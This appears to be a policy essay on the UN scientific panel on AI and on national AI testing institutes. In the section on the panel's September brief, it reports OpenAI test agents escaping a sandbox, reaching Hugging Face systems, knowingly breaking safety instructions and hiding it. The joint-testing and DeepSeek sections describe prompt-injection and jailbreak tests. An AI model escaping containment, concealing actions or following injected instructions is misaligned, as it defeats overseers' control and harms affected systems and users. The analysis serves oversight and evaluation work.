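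Neither position was unreasonable. A country with few AI researchers has good reason to want a formal way to take part, since it can't count on its scientists being chosen on reputation. But governments' guidance on administration can easily affect content, for example if they decide how many people work on each subject.

Governments agreed more readily on protecting the panel from large technology companies. Even so, Oweke says four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* identifies the panel's two Americans as Vipin Kumar, a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired professor from the University of Colorado, so the four company employees must have other nationalities. The limit of two members per nationality did not restrict how many members could work for American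 companies. The limit on affiliation would matter only if three of the four worked for the same company.

According to Oweke, the resolution is vague because governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles. It contains no rules on how members should settle disagreements, who should review their drafts or whether a member may publish a dissent. At the climate and biodiversity bodies, a plenary of all member states decides such rules. The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must work them out without guidance from governments. That gives the scientists a good deal of freedom but also a lot of institutional work to do before they can write anything.

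### Who provides the secretariat, and whether it may draft

Accounts of the panel's secretariat appear to conflict. According to Oweke, member states did not want ODET to run it and turned instead to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN bodies that deal with AI. He attributes this to UN bodies competing for mandates and money and sometimes lobbying governments against one another. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres said that ODET, the ITU and UNESCO would all supply staff and that his special envoy, Amandeep Gill, would coordinate them. Negotiators had removed all three bodies from the text on 4 June.

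Paragraph 10 of the resolution asks the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" from across the UN system, within existing resources and mandates. It mentions the inter-agency group as one source of support but does not make that group, or any single office, the secretariat. The Secretary-General therefore chooses the staff, and Guterres was free to take them from the three bodies. If Oweke is right about what governments intended, ODET has a bigger role than many of them wanted.

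The resolution does not explicitly say whether these staff may draft the report, but most of its wording suggests that the members will. Candidates must commit to taking a substantial part in "meeting, drafting and reviewing". UN employees cannot be members, and the resolution describes the secretariat's task only as support. Oweke says governments meant administrative and logistical help and did not want UN staff to advise on the content or working procedures.

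But the resolution never defines "support", and it does not forbid officials to prepare a passage that members then check, rewrite and adopt. The most sensible reading is that members must take part in the drafting and answer for every finding, while staff may help them. How much staff can help depends on the working methods the panel adopts. Members may well want a lot of help. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes the position as unpaid, and Oweke says the members meet mostly online and are largely unfamiliar with UN procedure. A secretariat that summarises the literature for 40 busy people could influence the report considerably, even if it wrote none of the final version.

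### From 2,600 candidates to 40 members

More than 2,600 people applied, about 65 for each place. Governments could nominate candidates, but a nomination did not guarantee a place. ODET, the ITU and UNESCO reviewed the applications, and Guterres sent his list to the Assembly in early February 2026. International civil servants therefore had more influence over the panel's membership than the resolution gives them over its reports.

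Guterres called the review independent in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. It was more independent of governments than the committee in the May draft would have been. But the three bodies that carried it out work on AI themselves and were going to staff the panel, so they were not outsiders. The resolution required the Secretary-General to publish the selection criteria, but not a shortlist or an explanation of why one candidate had done better than another.

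The people on the list specialise in subjects such as machine learning, cybersecurity, public health, child development and human rights. Most are AI experts, but they also include Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Evidently, members could work for a government and still serve in a personal capacity. Those who do have careers to think about, as did the seconded officials who worried Hammarskjöld.

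China and the United States each have two members, the most the rules allow. China's are Song Haitao, who leads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing specialist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The limit gives the two leading AI powers only four of the panel's 40 seats. This makes it harder for either to dominate, but it also leaves the panel without many of the people who know the most advanced systems best, unless it consults them informally as outside experts.

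### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly had adopted the resolution in August without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's record. But the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members, and 117 countries voted for the list. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Assembly has 193 members, so 72 countries did not record a position. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

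According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting, "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press identified her as Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission. It reported that she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that she complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

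The panel has less power than the objection about authority implies. It cannot regulate anything, and the resolution bars its reports from prescribing policy. But its findings feed into the Dialogue, whose co-chairs will later seek common understandings on international governance, so the American government had some reason to see the report as part of a larger political process. The complaint about transparency is harder to dismiss, because an open call doesn't show how officials cut 2,600 names down to 40.

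The two Americans on the panel, Kumar and Palmer, kept their seats after the US vote. If members had been national delegates, the US government could have refused to send any. Appointing members in a personal capacity lets a panel keep experts from a country whose government rejects it, but Kumar and Palmer can't provide the US government's data or its agreement.

Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation and ethics whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. Ukraine otherwise supported the panel and had joined a European Union statement welcoming it. But the Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could only accept Neznamov with the others, vote against everyone or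 abstain.

This objection was more precise than the American one, and the resolution does not adequately address it. Even if Neznamov fully declared his position at the bank, the resolution would not settle whether such a position is acceptable or who should decide. It also sets out no procedure for removing a member. The Ukrainian representative described his claims as "based on available information", and the UN's summary of the meeting records no reply from Russia.

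Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries in the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), backed the Secretary-General's list, praised its geographical range and regretted that anyone had called a vote. It also asked for the wider rules on AI to respect national sovereignty, the principle the United States had invoked against the panel. Mexico regretted the vote too. It expressed confidence in Guterres's selection, saying "reflection and diligence" had guided it, but gave the United States no new information about how he had chosen the names.

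Other supporters already had requests for the new members. China wanted them to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, as a "core issue". Iran asked them to listen to developing countries. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union, urged them to protect the panel's independence, which the EU considered essential to the panel's legitimacy. The British representative asked the 40 members to agree among themselves how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and then to publish the rules.

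## The United Nations panel on AI: its first reports and the dispute over its independence

The panel's 40 members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They had no rules of procedure and had to present findings four months later at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, followed by two briefs, one on 21 September about a security incident and one in November about AI capacity-building. No government had to approve any of these texts.

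The panel's independence remained in dispute. A week after the July report came out, researchers in Sweden argued that outsiders could not tell how the members had reached their conclusions or who might have influenced them.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) prepared its preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The panel's *FAQ* had announced an annual report for July, but the members called the result "preliminary". In a press release, the panel promised a first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The July report is nearly 60 pages long and covers benefits as well as risks, in areas from farming and education to cybersecurity and child safety.

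The members take responsibility for the content, but UN staff had some part in the drafting, which the General Assembly's resolution neither clearly allowed nor ruled out. The acknowledgements list three people from the United Nations University under "Editing and Drafting Support". These three answer to the panel on substance and to the university on administrative matters, an arrangement the panel presents as a safeguard for its scientific independence. Nine other UN officials, from bodies including the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office, served as rapporteurs. The panel doesn't explain what the rapporteurs did or whom they answered to.

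The panel's members have the legal status of UN experts on mission. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Article 100 of the UN Charter requires nearly the same of UN staff, but panel members are unpaid and most have another employer.

The panel's account of its process mentions no outside reviewers, and it describes wider consultation with external experts as a later step. Some of the mistakes in the text are of a kind that reviewers often catch:

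- The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy gives the figure as roughly 60%, limits it to the United States and uses 1940 as the starting year.
- To support a claim that well-designed AI tools have improved learning, the panel cites a 2017 article about a programme that gave laptops to children.
- Two entries in the reference list have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one of them is wrong.

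None of these mistakes undermines a main finding, and most long reports contain a few. But governments are supposed to be able to rely on this text without checking it themselves.

The resolution was meant to create a scientific body, and the panel describes its task as documenting both consensus and disagreement. It says the report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. It also calls this agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a slip for "unanimous". The report includes no named dissents like those the Irish member attached to the British-hosted interim report in 2024.

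The panel does report disagreement among other researchers, especially in economics. It cites a conservative estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and a scenario of full automation in which output grows about tenfold and real wages fall sharply. It also contrasts an American study, which found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, with Danish data that show almost no effect. It lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI could help non-state groups cause a pandemic. However, it presents hardly any competing views on the loss of human control over AI systems, although experts disagree about that at least as much as about wages.

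### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI then published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. AI agents are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. During tests at OpenAI, agents had broken out of a restricted environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, so the panel produced its assessment in about two months.

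The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), states that its findings do not need UN review or approval, and it mentions no outside scientific review. Oweke writes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, though the difference may have been small in this case, given how the July report was produced.

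The panel draws two lessons from the incident. The first is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Common Dreams quotes passages about failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The second is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it.

The panel argues that the problem with goals is the more serious one because it doesn't get better as AI improves. More capable systems make fewer errors from lack of knowledge, but if a system is working towards a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, better planning makes it more effective at reaching that goal. The panel concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It separates what happened this summer from what might happen later. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it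 does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

The text is carefully structured for something written so quickly, but some of its wording is less careful. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), a Chilean news report, quotes the panel as calling the agents' conduct malicious because their written reasoning identified the actions as unauthorised and, according to the logs, they went ahead and tried to hide them. A reader could accept these facts and still doubt that "malicious" is the right word for software. The press release doesn't record whether any of the 40 members had such doubts.

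### The brief on capacity-building

The November brief covers what countries need in order to benefit from AI. The UN Innovation Network (UNIN) summarizes the main findings in *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, an entry in its online library dated 20 November 2026. Countries do not have to develop the most advanced models themselves, and systems built for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. But many models perform much worse in underrepresented languages, and in some of those languages users can get around the safety protections more easily. The panel suggests that countries work with native speakers to build their own tests. UNIN does not report how long the brief took, who reviewed it or whether the panel's members disagreed.

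In February, China had asked the panel to give this subject priority. In July, the panel wrote that it would take the outcomes of the Geneva dialogue into account and that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", which is much more than the resolution requires.

There is no proof that China's request led to the brief, and the subject is an obvious choice for a UN body. If governments did influence the choice, it would resemble the Nebraska case, in which water users chose the questions and scientists answered them. The risk is that a panel with limited time will spend less of it on questions that governments would rather not ask.

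### Could a text that needed approval have carried these findings?

In the July report, the panel observes that AI developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. Without independent testing, it says, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". Most governments could probably have accepted that sentence, but the United States, which is home to many of the companies concerned and had voted against the panel's appointment, might well have objected. If governments had had to approve the report line by line, that objection could have been enough to weaken the sentence.

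Other passages would have caused trouble with different governments. The panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". It also cites a study of 37 countries which found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. Delegates from such countries would have had an obvious reason to ask for the removal of both passages. The panel also reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. That finding would have been more likely to stay in, because it comes from published data and developing countries can use it to argue for investment.

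Timing would have been a bigger obstacle than wording for the September brief. Officials would have needed to study a technical incident at an American company, consult their governments and negotiate a text within weeks. They might have managed a short statement, but it would have been unlikely to include the panel's argument about training methods.

The panel's members did not need government approval for their report, but they were still cautious in places. Scientists who hope that every government will read their report have their own reasons to be diplomatic. In a box on elections, the members describe robocalls that imitated "a sitting Head of State" before a primary, without naming Joe Biden or the United States. They name Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election, only in a footnote.

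The panel also gave up the advantage of having governments approve its text. If American delegates had approved the sentence about developer goodwill, even in a weaker form, their government would have found the sentence harder to dismiss later.

### The critique from Umeå

Five researchers at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab wrote the Swedish critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They reported finding no evidence of capture and said they did not doubt the members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to publish enough for others to check its independence. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the critique did not come from opponents of the project.

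They thought it was unclear whether states could filter the panel's reports, but the resolution had already largely answered that question. Their other points, about interests, money, staff and method, are harder to answer.

#### Members' interests

The July report includes none of the declarations of interest that members must make. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the practice of three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a public, searchable database of its experts' forms. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend a public database like the European Medicines Agency's, along with a committee and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion.

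This is more pressing because four members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Oweke doesn't name them, but from the biographies on the panel's *Panel Members* page, they appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. In July, the panel's press release described all the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". That fairly describes the role they have promised to play, but not their employment.

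A box on open-source AI in the July report mentions Google's Gemma, GigaChat from the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank, and Meta's Llama models, which it calls "powerful". Employees of all three companies sit on the panel, including Andrei Neznamov, the Sberbank manager whose appointment Ukraine had opposed. A neutral author might well have mentioned the same models, and company scientists know things about advanced AI that academics don't. But readers might want to know who drafted the box and whether anyone recused themselves, and the panel doesn't disclose either.

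Interests other than company jobs also matter. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan helps fund the panel. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit working on safer alternatives to AI agents, and the September brief criticises the way companies train agents. He is open about his views, and they may be correct. Declarations of interests and outside review would help readers judge the argument separately from the person making it.

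#### Money

The resolution had directed the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources. The panel's secretariat nevertheless thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, for support "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". It gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate money from help in kind.

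Tucker and colleagues point out that a panel that warns about the concentration of AI power depends on three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth. (Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money.) They want donors to pay into a common pool so that nobody can connect one government's contribution with a particular output. A pool would make it harder for donors to fund only the subjects they like, but with so few donors, any one of them could still damage the panel by leaving.

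#### The secretariat

ODET, the UN's digital technology office, coordinates the panel's secretariat and raises its funds. Tucker and colleagues note that the office has its own policy mandate and ask for a clear firewall between its staff and the scientific work. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct that work but may give "substantive support as requested by the Panel". The drafting staff must report to the panel, which provides a partial firewall, but this rule covers only three people.

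Parts of the July report suggest why the panel might need stronger safeguards for its independence. The panel assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks like those from AI. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and says that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. ODET would be a natural candidate to run such a platform. These are judgements about institutions, in a report that is not supposed to prescribe policy, and they favour the organisation that supplied the panel's staff, though the members may have reached them independently.

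#### Disagreement and evidence

Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel smoothed over its members' disagreements. They ask it to explain what counts as consensus, to present rival scientific positions and to state its confidence in each finding. The economics chapter presents rival positions quite well, so their criticism applies better to the passages on AI agents and loss of control.

Tucker and colleagues also call the panel inconsistent for warning that companies test their own products while relying heavily on evidence from those companies or from groups close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and estimates of how fast agents are improving. These are not ideal, because the panel took much of this from Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations that do not sell AI models. A stronger example is the panel's box on cyberattacks, which draws on Anthropic's announcement about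 its Mythos model and an article by Mozilla, which had used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser.

The panel can do little about this because it can't do its own research or demand a company's data. But it could mark which claims come from a developer and which ones someone else has checked. When the July report came out, Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, said that the report's account of AI's unequal benefits was now "independently verified". The members had reviewed published studies, which is useful but does not verify the findings.

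The critique pays less attention to another kind of dependence, the panel's use of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. The panel cites that report for one of its central ideas, that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because by the time they have good evidence about a risk, it may be too late to act. The two assessments are right to cite each other where their work overlaps, but a government that sees the same warning in both should not count it as two independent findings.

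The critique is weakest on the panel's priorities. Tucker and colleagues think the report emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the interests of some prominent members, and covers existing harms in much less depth. But at least five of the eight main findings are about unequal access, the conditions for useful AI, disinformation or human rights. The researchers also object that the panel dismisses existing laws such as the EU's AI Act as unfit for the most advanced models. The panel calls current rules fragmented, but it also writes that "most instruments needed already exist". The researchers are right, though, that the panel never explains how it chose and ranked its subjects.

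In the press release for the September brief, the panel repeated its assurances of independence but gave no further details about donors, members' interests or how it handles disagreement.

### Praise, and evidence of use

The United States, China and the Group of 77 had all taken positions on the panel before it published anything, so their later praise or criticism is weak evidence about the quality of its reports. The panel was due to present its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 30 members attending. Guterres urged leaders to use this "shared evidence" to act together.

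Guterres also backed the September brief within hours, according to the dpa-AFX news report *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. He encouraged experts from leading AI companies and national AI safety institutes to engage further. Their input could give the panel some of the technical review it lacks, although company contributions would make it more important to publish declarations of interest. His support shows that the UN leadership backs the panel, but it reveals little about governments' opinions because he had chosen the 40 names himself.

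On the day the brief came out, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led 22 countries in adopting a declaration, on the sidelines of the General Assembly, that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". Guterres noted its call for states to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. That call goes well beyond anything the panel may recommend.

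The declaration is better evidence of political interest than Guterres's praise is, but it doesn't show that the panel changed anyone's mind. Diplomats usually settle such texts in advance, so a brief published the same day is unlikely to have influenced the wording unless governments saw it early. The incident had been public since July, and leaders could have drawn their own conclusions from it. The 22 countries are also only about a ninth of the UN's members.

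A law, testing requirement or negotiating text that relies on a particular finding would be clearer evidence of use. The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be an early opportunity to look for such evidence. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform that meeting.

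## National AI institutes that test models and publish their own findings

The UN panel cannot run experiments, so it depends on tests by others, including national AI institutes. These are public bodies that test AI models. The British and American institutes have examined some models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Each institute's government employs the staff, sets their priorities and publishes the results under its own name, so no other country has to agree to the wording.

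Even these institutes depend on developers for access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that many rigorous audits need more than the ability to send a model questions and read its answers.

If governments could compare their institutes' findings, they might reach a shared understanding of AI risk without having to agree on who should write a joint report.

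### Ten members and a coordinator

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of testing. The members had been comparing test methods from the start, so their work probably didn't change much.

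The UK also became the network's coordinator. The announcement mentions no staff, budget or office for the network itself, and the members appear to do all the work. Singapore and the UK led its most recent joint test, the US hosted the San Diego meeting, and individual institutes write papers on unsettled questions. The British institute also hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, so it helps organise two international projects.

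So far the members have agreed mainly on methods. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AISI, lists the principles they agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, describe it well enough for others to repeat, estimate the uncertainty in the results, and consider different languages and cultures. The members did not settle how much evaluators should disclose when openness might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

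The institutes completed their first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers the settings and scoring rules that evaluators need to align to get comparable results. The Canadian institute has since argued for disclosing as much as possible, except for material such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards. Neither document contains a joint finding about how dangerous any model is.

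### The third joint test

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The latest that Adan and colleagues found was in July 2025 and dealt with AI agents. All ten members except the United States took part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report the results but say the main aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rank models. They identify the models only by letters.

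| | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Cyberattack skills |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Who ran the models | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | The UK, the EU and Australia |
| Main models tested | A (larger, closed) and B (smaller, open) | E and F (both open-source) |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 40 from the Cybench collection and 79 from Intercode |
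| Attempts in the standard test | One per task | Ten per task |

In the fraud and leaks part, the agents had simulated tools, such as a program for reading files, so they could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was innocent but risky, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password. An agent passed if it refused the malicious tasks and completed the others safely, or asked for clarification where needed.

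Model A passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. Model B averaged 23%. Not every failure involved a dangerous action, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or using its tools badly. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in such execution failures. The samples were also small, so a gap of two percentage points between languages amounts to about three tasks.

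Each institute supplied annotators to score the results in its languages, and the annotators did not always agree. Sometimes one saw harm in a record of an agent's actions where another saw none. They disagreed, for example, over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some annotators also forced unclear cases into a pass or a fail, while others marked them as impossible to assess.

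Two other AI models scored the same records. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were stricter than the human annotators in Mandarin, but they were usually more lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for going along with part of the request, but some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished. A government that relied on automated scoring could therefore report a safer model than one that paid people to read the records, even if both had run the same test.

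In the cyber part, the British, EU and Australian teams tested the same two models from the same starting settings, and then each team varied different settings. This design is better for finding out which settings matter than for comparing governments' scores. The choice of tasks mattered most, since both models did far worse on Cybench than on Intercode. Changing the agents' instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced Model E's success but not Model F's. South Korea had found no significant effect of temperature on Model A in the fraud and leaks tests.

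Chance also strongly affected the results. Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the Intercode tasks, and Model F did so on 57%. Two institutes that each tried such a task once could honestly publish opposite results for the same model.

### Who controlled the joint tests

Even without an international secretariat, a few participants had much more control than the rest. Adan and colleagues reviewed the records of all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running models in any of the exercises.

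Kenya's role grew over time. In the second exercise, its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring framework. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member.

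The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a bigger role. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. That would spread control more evenly, though it might make the results harder to compare if each institute built its own tools.

The United States had some influence on the third exercise without taking part, because the teams used a version of Cybench that the American institute had prepared.

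### New names and national aims

Governments also change what their institutes are for. In February 2025, the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST also credits CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, with founding the network in November 2024.

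The two governments described the San Diego agreement differently. AISI wrote about trust and confident adoption. NIST wrote that CAISI takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". A national delegate could have written the same, but AISI's list of agreed principles includes no such aims. It seems easier to keep national aims out of a shared method than out of decisions about whose models to test and how to announce the results.

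### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, at the end of September 2025. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* traces it to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for federal evaluation of foreign AI systems. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main figures:

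- Hijacking: agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions, which led them to simulate phishing and data theft.
- Jailbreaking: DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- Political content: DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives at four times the American rate.
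- Cost: one American model was on average 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

The US government presented its tests of DeepSeek's models as a national security matter rather than as neutral measurements. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists risks to US national security among its headline findings. The report used the term "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025). Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on such models "dangerous and shortsighted". His department oversees CAISI and promotes American exports, so it had a commercial as well as a political interest in the outcome.

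That interest is a good reason to check the results, but it doesn't make them wrong. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the Chinese government or DeepSeek's customers can rerun the jailbreaking test if they know the prompts and scoring rules. The gap between 8% and 94% is also much larger than the disagreement between AI judges and people in the network's joint test, so scoring errors of that size are unlikely to explain it.

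The evaluation would have other problems even if a neutral country had run it. The hijacking figure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often either group of agents followed malicious instructions. It also compares a DeepSeek model from May 2025 with a group that included GPT-5, released that August. And a company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters that a downloaded copy lacks. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss can be downloaded, so its separate results would be the fairest comparison for DeepSeek's.

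The identity of the evaluator matters most in the political test. The evaluator has to decide which statements count as Communist Party narratives and when an answer repeats one, and Chinese and American officials would probably decide differently. A test built around one government's narratives also can't show whether American models repeat Washington's. Whoever picks the 19 benchmarks also has a lot of influence over the performance results, since the choice of tasks affected success more than any other variable in the joint cyber tests.

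Nine governments jointly published scores for models identified only as A to F, while the US institute, CAISI, named DeepSeek in its own results. Governments can agree on anonymous results more easily, but such results are of little use to a ministry or company deciding which model to buy. A second national institute could repeat CAISI's tests and publish the results under its own name, with the models identified. If Singapore or France got similar numbers, CAISI's findings would be much harder to dismiss as American trade policy.

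### National reports, collated by an international body

International agencies already have a way to combine national findings. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University describes it in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. Each state collects and analyses its own data within a common framework, then an international body compiles the reports and may ask for more information. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks this way, the International Civil Aviation Organization provides a risk-assessment tool for national regulators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses national self-assessments of nuclear risk.

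Fournier-Tombs sees several advantages in national assessments: national bodies know their own laws and circumstances, they are more likely to act on an assessment they made themselves, and leaving the work to them costs the UN less than doing it itself. For AI, national bodies may also have better access to evidence. A company that lets its own government test an unreleased model may not let a UN official do so, and a government may be willing to report a conclusion from secret evidence that it would never hand over.

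However, the reports may not be comparable. Fournier-Tombs warns that their quality can vary widely, that countries may apply the same method differently, and that some reports will arrive late or incomplete. In the joint cyber tests, Model F solved more than half of the Intercode tasks within a budget of 125,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), but neither model got much beyond 5% on Cybench with 150,000. If one government reported the Intercode figure and another the Cybench figure, a reader of the collated table might think they had tested two very different systems.

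A common framework could fix that problem, and the network's guidance is a start, but a framework would do less about incentives. A state may want its reports to make its own companies look safe and a rival's companies look unsafe. The collating body can send follow-up questions, but it can't check the answers unless it has some access to the models itself.

Alternatively, the UN could assess each country itself, as it does for the risk of famine. Fournier-Tombs notes that this makes comparison easier but takes far more money and coordination. She suggests that the UN panel on AI begin with a global assessment and add national ones later, perhaps with the help of an outside observatory.

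### The US–China dialogue

China is outside the network, so the two leading AI powers have no shared forum there for comparing test results, but they now have a direct dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that, after a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two countries' leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

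Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites a Chinese commerce ministry statement that the two countries had already held a first session and exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI. The next session was due before the end of November. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue, which is part of the two countries' trade talks.

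On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that he confirmed they would set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents. A week later, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

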